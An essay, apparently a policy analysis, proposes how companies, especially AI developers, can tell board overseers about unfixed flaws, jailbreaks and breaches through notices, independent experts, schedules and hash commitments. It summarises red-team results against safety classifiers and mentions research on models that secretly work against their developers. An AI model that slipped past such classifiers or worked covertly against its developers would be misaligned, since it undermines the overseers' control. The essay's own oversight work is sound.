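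Suppose 1,000 vendors each hold one unfixed flaw, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in during the year (invented figures). Thieves would steal ten flaws on average. If every vendor also sends its flaw to a clearinghouse with the same 1% risk, the average almost doubles, to about 20, because each flaw is now stored in two places. The clearinghouse would lose nothing in 99 years out of 100, but all 1,000 flaws in the other. Its risk would probably also rise above 1% unless its security were unusually good, because attackers will work harder to steal 1,000 flaws than one.

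In November 2026, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack and didn't disclose what the attackers might have seen, according to *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Gold Eagle's reports arrive through Carnegie Mellon's platform, so the hack didn't necessarily expose any of them. But the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and the White House didn't explain in its launch statement how the government would protect what companies send.

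European lawmakers faced the same objection in October 2023, when more than 50 security experts signed an open letter warning that a draft of the Cyber Resilience Act would give dozens of government agencies a live list of unpatched flaws. The experts wanted manufacturers to report only after a fix was available. The lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, reasoning that authorities can't warn or help anyone if they learn about attacks weeks later, but they added protections. The national team that receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries on security grounds, including when the flaw is under coordinated disclosure. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first gets little beyond the product's name and the general nature of the attack.

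This is a good answer for flaws that attackers are already using, because secrecy has partly failed by then and the early reports contain no attack code. But an AI agent that knows the product and the general type of flaw may be able to find the rest, as Madhavapeddy's experiment with a rough description suggested, so a stolen collection of 72-hour notices could still let many attackers exploit flaws that only one group had been using. The answer is weaker for Gold Eagle, which also collects flaws that nobody has exploited. VINCE already held unfixed flaws before Gold Eagle existed, though, and if Lorenc is right about where finders will go, the clearinghouse will hold only a small share of what an attacker would like to steal.

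### One breach and its deadlines

Suppose an AI developer has listed its shares in New York, signed the EU code and built a model above California's threshold. It also sells a desktop app in Europe. Intruders use a flaw in the app to enter customers' computers and then the company's own network, where they copy the model's weights.

| Date in December 2026 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 9, 9 a.m. | Engineers confirm the attacks and the theft |
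| Thursday 10, 9 a.m. | Cyber Resilience Act warning due |
| Friday 11 | Managers decide that the breach is material |
| Saturday 12, 9 a.m. | Fuller Cyber Resilience Act notice due |
| Monday 14 | Report to the AI Office due under the code |
| Tuesday 15 | The company learns that an attack using the stolen model has injured a hospital patient |
| Wednesday 16 | The company releases a patch |
| Thursday 17 | Form 8-K due |
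| Friday 18 | The board's safety committee holds its regular meeting |
| Wednesday 30 | California report and final Cyber Resilience Act report due |

California's reporting period would start with the injury on 15 December, not the theft on 9 December. If more patients were in imminent danger, the company would have to alert an appropriate authority by 16 December. If the same events happened a month later, New York's 72-hour deadline would also apply. The European deadlines are independent of the American ones, so even if the Attorney General delayed the Form 8-K, the European reports would still be due on 10, 12 and 14 December. European privacy law would add another 72-hour deadline if the intruders had taken personal data.

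If the directors heard nothing until their regular meeting, European officials would have known about the attacks for eight days and investors for one. That is unlikely after a theft this serious, since most lawyers would want directors to see a Form 8-K before the company filed it. More realistically, a compliance officer working through a checklist could send the 24-hour warning on the first night before anyone thought of calling a director. If an incident were smaller and never became material, the company could report it to the European authorities without telling the board.

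None of these reporting rules sets a deadline for telling directors about a breach. The SEC requires listed companies to describe each year how their boards oversee cybersecurity risks and how directors learn about them. A company with a slow process can comply by describing it accurately. Signatories to the EU code are expected to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body, but the code sets no deadline for telling that body about an incident.

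SB 53's employee protections come closest. Large developers must run an anonymous channel through which staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The company must share those reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. This gives engineers a route to the board that management can't lawfully close. But it depends on an employee deciding to use it, and a report could wait up to three months to reach the board, which is a long time during a breach.

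A company can close the gap by requiring whoever sends a report to an authority to send the same text to the board's contact director, at the same time or earlier. This adds almost no risk because the first reports contain so little technical detail, and the duty officer has to write them anyway. The rule should also cover voluntary reports, including any that Anthropic makes to the government about a jailbreak.

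## What an overseer can be told before the fix

The law doesn't require a company to report most unfixed flaws, so copying every legal report to its contact director will still leave her uninformed about them. The company has to decide what to tell her about these flaws, and it can tell her something without handing over the engineers' file.

### Four levels of information

| Level | What it contains | Decision it supports | What a leak would give an attacker | Who receives it |
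|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A reference number, the severity and the dates | Whether to ask for more before a launch, a purchase or an appointment | The knowledge that a flaw exists | The contact director and a deputy |
| Briefing | The likely harm, the temporary protections, the options and their costs | Whether to delay, restrict use or accept the risk | A reason to attack soon and a rough idea of where to look | The committee that has to decide |
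| Technical detail | Everything needed to reproduce the flaw | Whether the committee can rely on management's account | The attack itself | One named expert for each flaw |
| Full record | What the flaw allowed, who knew and when, and why the repair took as long as it did | Whether to change budgets, rules, managers or directors | Little, if the fix holds | The committee, then trustees and outside reviewers |

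An overseer's notice would keep the severity and the dates from CNCF's template for engineers, but leave out the technical summary, affected versions, attack scenario and commands. For a jailbreak, it might read: "Matter 14, logged 1 February. High severity, critical if the method becomes public. Rated by the safeguards team; the finder agrees. Next test 11 February." The director can then ask whether the launch planned for 8 February should wait. A thief who reads her email would learn that the model has a serious jailbreak, which attackers probably assumed already.

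A briefing is harder to write safely, because a description of the harm often hints at the flaw. It should describe the harm in general terms and deal mainly with the options. Before a launch, the company might delay for three weeks, release the model only to customers it has checked, add a filter that also blocks 4% of legitimate requests, or launch as planned (the figures are invented). The committee can compare these options without knowing how the jailbreak works. Management should give the briefing at a meeting and collect any papers afterwards, since an attacker could learn from a list of rejected options which protections are missing.

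The engineers have fixed the flaw by the time the full record is sent, so the record can usually go to more people. For a jailbreak, the company should remove the prompts from the record before sharing it. Trustees who mainly choose directors can normally wait for the full record.

### One director and one expert

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Planning for critical vulnerabilities* (2022) advises boards to consider nominating one director to deal with senior executives when a critical flaw appears, ideally someone with skills in cybersecurity, operations or risk management. The directorate, a government intelligence and security agency, wanted boards to decide quickly. It published the advice just after the Log4j flaw, which was already public and being exploited, so secrecy wasn't its concern.

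The arrangement suits embargoes too, because the company has only one inbox to protect and one person to train in the handling rules. But a single director can be ill, travelling or have a conflict of interest, so the board also needs a deputy. The board should choose both people, since management might prefer someone who asks few questions. The contact director also needs a clear duty to tell the committee about a flaw before any decision the flaw could affect, or she too will be keeping it secret from the board.

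An overseer usually can't tell whether a notice is accurate, so someone independent has to read the technical file. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's jailbreak report for Anthropic, was well qualified, but Anthropic chose her itself. A committee should make that choice, and it could copy the criteria in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under that policy, outside reviewers must have experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate there. They also shouldn't depend entirely on AI developers for their income and reputation. For a flaw in a company's network, the committee would look for experience in network security instead of model testing.

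Payment is a weak point. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Hiring someone to read one file costs far less than funding a permanent team, so the committee could pay for it from a budget that management doesn't control.

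The expert also needs a definite task. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo focuses on models that secretly work against their developers, but the same method suits an unfixed flaw. Management might claim in writing that the severity rating is right, that the temporary filter stops close variations of the known prompts, that nobody outside the company has used the flaw, and that the fix will be ready by a certain date. The expert marks each claim as confirmed, wrong or untested, and reports whether management left out anything important. The committee receives her marks and a few sentences of non-technical explanation.

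### Reading without taking copies

The expert can read the file at the company's office, on the company's equipment, and leave her notes there. This keeps the file off her own laptop and her employer's network, where the company couldn't protect it.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a partial precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company gives evaluators access to that information so they can publish their conclusions about the risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic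 can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Nobody has settled whether evaluators like these should be told about unfixed flaws. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed in November that American law require embedded evaluators, and such a law might eventually produce those standards.

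A serious drawback of supervised reading is that the company chooses what the reader sees, as OpenAI at first did with METR after the Hugging Face incident. An expert should therefore be able to ask for more, question the engineers in private and run a test herself. If the company refuses, she should tell the committee what she asked for. After a breach, she should read on a machine that isn't connected to the company's network, in case the intruder is still there.

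### A redacted report backed by a full one

A company can also write one complete report and release a version with the dangerous parts removed. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of an internal report that contained more company secrets, unfinished analysis and information that could help attackers.

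The public version still contained much of what a director would want from a briefing. In a public test of earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Later testing of newer classifiers found several jailbreaks, and Anthropic wrote that it had an effective remedy for each. It predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would generally be public for no more than one day in every five to ten. It also estimated that many classifier adjustments would take one to ten days, and that attacks requiring a new kind of defence would take weeks or months to fix.

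None of this would help anyone repeat an attack. A committee could also have checked the prediction a year later by asking on how many days such a jailbreak had been public.

Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models, which is easy to defend because they describe how someone might use an AI model to build a weapon. It also withheld how it would protect models that run on other companies' systems, citing confidentiality. A board might need to know this before approving a deal with a cloud provider, and Anthropic could have summarised it for a director without naming any partner's weaknesses.

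A reader of the public version can't tell whether the redactions hide something that would change the conclusion. Someone has to compare the public and unredacted versions and report on the difference.

### What Anthropic's policy gives its overseers

Anthropic's current policy provides for that comparison. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, effective since 8 July, as the latest on 2 December. Under this version, the company publishes a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and staff criticism of the draft.

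This usually lets directors and trustees object only after management has decided. Anthropic requires their approval when management's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company may redact their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it explicitly rules out redacting material just because it is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and whether any of them matter to a point where they disagree with Anthropic.

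In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the trustees the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, and began requiring regular briefings for them. A trustee who doubts what management says about jailbreaks in a risk report could ask for a private review of that section.

Without such a request, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that prevent outsiders from judging the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The term refers mainly to models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with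 acknowledged uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short. The compulsory review applies only once a model has crossed the threshold, so it may not have taken effect yet. METR has nevertheless reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year.

These arrangements are good for judging risk in general, but neither the rules on risk reports nor those on governance set a deadline for telling the board about an individual unfixed flaw. Each report has a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If a flaw emerged just after the cut-off, the board might not read about it for roughly seven months, and the next report might not mention it at all.

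The closest thing to a notification requirement covers violations of the policy itself. If an employee reports a violation, and Anthropic finds that it happened and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board. But a dangerous jailbreak can exist without anyone having violated the policy.

Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If that many people can safely read these reports, a few directors can probably be trusted with a much shorter notice of an unfixed flaw.

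### Sealing a report with a hash

An overseer who agrees to wait for a report needs to know that management won't rewrite it in the meantime, which a hash commitment can show. Anthropic's ledger of flaws in other companies' software relies on hashes, and a board could use hashes too, with one addition.

Suppose management finishes a report, m, on 4 February and will open it in March. The company first generates random data, r. metamorphic_log's *MetamorphicLog.Commitment*, the documentation for software that checks such commitments, uses 32 bytes. The company then joins r and m and runs them through a hash function, H, which produces a short fingerprint of fixed length, c = H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means "followed by". The company gives c to the contact director and keeps r and m locked away.

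In March it hands over the report and the random data. The expert runs the same calculation and compares the result with the director's copy of the fingerprint. If someone has changed even a comma in the report, the two won't match. Kalzumeus' *dropping hashes* stresses that the original fingerprint must be kept where nobody can edit it. A director's company email account is a poor choice because management's IT staff may control it. She could print the fingerprint and take it home, because it reveals nothing about the report.

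The fingerprint reveals nothing about the report only because random data is added before the fingerprint is computed. Without that data, anyone could guess what the report says, compute the fingerprint of the guess and see whether it matches. A short report on a standard form might name one of 200 systems, one of four severity levels and one of 365 dates. That allows only 292,000 possible versions, and a laptop could try them all in seconds. With 32 random bytes added, an attacker would also have to guess one of about 10^77 possible values for each version, which is infeasible. The company must therefore keep the random data secret until it reveals the report.

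A matching fingerprint proves that the report hasn't changed since the company deposited it, but not that the report was true or complete. Managers could seal a false account in February and open it unchanged in March. They could also seal a frank report and a flattering one, then open whichever suited them. The contact director can prevent this by numbering every deposit and requiring an explanation for any that the company doesn't open.

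Anthropic has a similar rule for its ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. If it withdraws an entry, the hash and date remain visible, marked as withdrawn. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the public sees only an entry's hash and date. Anthropic then adds the status and severity, and it names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

In the middle stage, outsiders have something close to a notice. They can see that a high-severity flaw is waiting for repair, but not which of several hundred projects contains it. An AI developer has fewer systems, so a similar entry would make the flawed one easier to identify, and it would be safer to send such entries to its overseers than to publish them.

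Anthropic doesn't mention adding random data when it explains the ledger. If it doesn't add any, the risk is probably small, because a detailed description of a software flaw is very hard to guess word for word. A four-line board report would be easier to guess, so it would need the random data.

### An illustration with three flaws

The company and problems in the illustrative schedule below are invented. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, staff log a high-severity jailbreak, an exposed credential system (the internal service that stores passwords and access keys) and a breach. Each interval comes from an existing norm, named in the last column.

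| Step | Jailbreak | Credential system | Breach | Where the interval comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the contact director | 4 February | 4 February | 2 February | 72 hours, as in New York's RAISE Act; for the breach, 24 hours, as in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| Briefing to the committee | 9 February | 9 February | 4 February | Six business days, OpenAI's limit for publishing a simple incident; for the breach, 72 hours, as in the Cyber Resilience Act |
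| Expert receives the file | 11 February | 11 February | 9 February | One week after the notice, from Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers |
| Management asks for more time | 24 February | 24 February | 17 February | One week before the record is due, adapted from the same rule |
| Record due | 3 March | 3 March | 24 February | 30 days, Anthropic's 2027 deadline for serious flaws in other people's software; for the breach, 14 days after the fix, as in the Cyber Resilience Act |
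| Committee's decision, on the day the record is due | Grants 14 days | Refuses | Grants 30 days for one part | 14 days, Project Zero's grace period; 30 days, the longest first delay under the SEC's rule |
| Record released to the committee | 17 March | 3 March | 24 February, and the last part by 26 March | The due date plus any extension |

The jailbreak affects a model that the public already uses. At the briefing, the committee agrees to leave the model available while engineers adjust a classifier. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that such repairs often take one to ten days, so the committee asks for the new classifier by 11 February, the day the expert receives the file. She finds that the classifier blocks the original prompts but misses some close variations. On 24 February, management asks for two more weeks and commits to releasing a retrained classifier by 17 March. The committee agrees,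 on condition that until then the company lets only customers it has checked use the model for the affected subject. On 17 March the committee receives the record, with the prompts removed, which was due that day even if the retrained classifier was late.

The notice about the credential system mentions only "an internal weakness" and doesn't name the system. By 22 February, engineers have replaced every password and key, and the expert has confirmed that the logs show no misuse of the old ones. Management still asks for 14 more days to add its plans for a new system to the record. The committee refuses because Project Zero's grace period is for repairs that are nearly finished, and this one is already done. The plans can follow separately.

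The first notice about the breach gives the severity as "not yet known". Two days later, management tells the committee that an intruder has copied internal documents. Responders close the intruder's way in on 10 February, and the expert, who has had the file for a day, checks that it is closed. The police then begin to suspect an employee and ask the company not to reveal the name. On 24 February, the committee receives the rest of the record except the part about the employee, which it agrees to wait up to 30 days for. None of this delays the company's reports to regulators, investors or people whose data the intruder took.

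Some of the intervals fit better than others. Regulators chose 72 hours for incidents and exploited flaws, so it is a strict limit for a flaw that nobody has used. Project Zero takes about a week to announce a flaw, but its notices are public and harder to correct. The deadline for requesting an extension fits least well, since Anthropic's one-week rule covers passing on a report rather than requesting more time. The schedule leaves out the 30 days that Anthropic gives reviewers to comment, because a jailbreak could do great harm in that time. The expert here also has only a single file to read, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to more than 80 pages.

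### Three objections

The schedule doesn't require directors to judge technical matters, which most of them can't do. The committee decided whether to restrict a model, whether a finished repair justified a delay, and whether to wait for an employee's name. Drug companies use a similar arrangement. An independent committee reviews a trial's confidential results while it is running and advises the company whether to continue, usually without showing the company the data.

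Some directors, such as Zico Kolter at OpenAI, could read the file themselves, but they would be more useful questioning the expert. A director who has read the file becomes another person attackers could target, and his colleagues still have to take his word for what it says.

The objection is stronger when the expert and the engineers disagree, because directors must then decide whom to believe about something they don't understand. They could pay for another expert, but that takes time and means one more person knows about the attack. A simpler rule is to act on the more worrying opinion until a test settles the question, provided the company can easily reverse the precaution. That would allow restricting a feature for a week, but not cancelling a product.

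Security teams are more likely to object that telling more people increases the risk of a leak. The schedule gives the attack itself to only one more person, the expert. In the earlier example of 40 engineers, an expert as careful as they are raises the chance that the attack leaks by less than half a percentage point. The directors don't raise it at all, because they don't receive the attack.

Overseers could still leak the fact that a flaw exists, or reveal it by their behaviour. If the contact director hears from the security team only when something is wrong, anyone who can see her calendar can tell when there is a problem. The company can send her a notice every Monday, even when it has nothing new to report, so that most notices attract no attention, though an urgent one would still stand out.

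A harder objection to answer is that managers can avoid giving notice of a flaw by understating its severity. Wherever the board sets the level that requires a notice, they will have a reason to rate awkward flaws just below it. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks doesn't prevent this, because the developer chooses the scores.

Ratings can differ even when nobody has a motive to distort them. Anthropic compares Claude's ratings of flaws in open-source software with those of outside security firms, and they match exactly for 88% of 1,868 flaws. The firms rated 1,411 of the flaws high or critical, but Claude had rated 38 of those medium or low. A committee that relied on Claude's ratings and was notified only of high and critical flaws would therefore have missed about one serious flaw in 37. Claude rated flaws too high about three times as often as too low. But Anthropic had no reason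 to play down flaws in other people's software, and a company rating flaws in its own software could underrate a much larger share.

The contact director should therefore receive a monthly count of all flaws logged at each level, including those that didn't need a notice. The company should also seal each first rating with a hash, so that nobody can quietly change it after the flaw turns out to be serious. And the expert, not management, should pick some of the lower-rated flaws at random and reread them.

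Suppose management rates 60 flaws medium or low in one quarter, and three of them should have been high. If the expert rereads ten at random, she has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the three. If management makes the same errors every quarter, her chance of picking at least one underrated flaw within a year is 89%. She can then give the committee a comparison of management's ratings with her own, like Anthropic's, which would show whether the errors mostly favour management.

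Sampling can't reveal a flaw that nobody logged. To learn of one, the committee depends on an employee who knows about it and trusts the company enough to write to the contact director.
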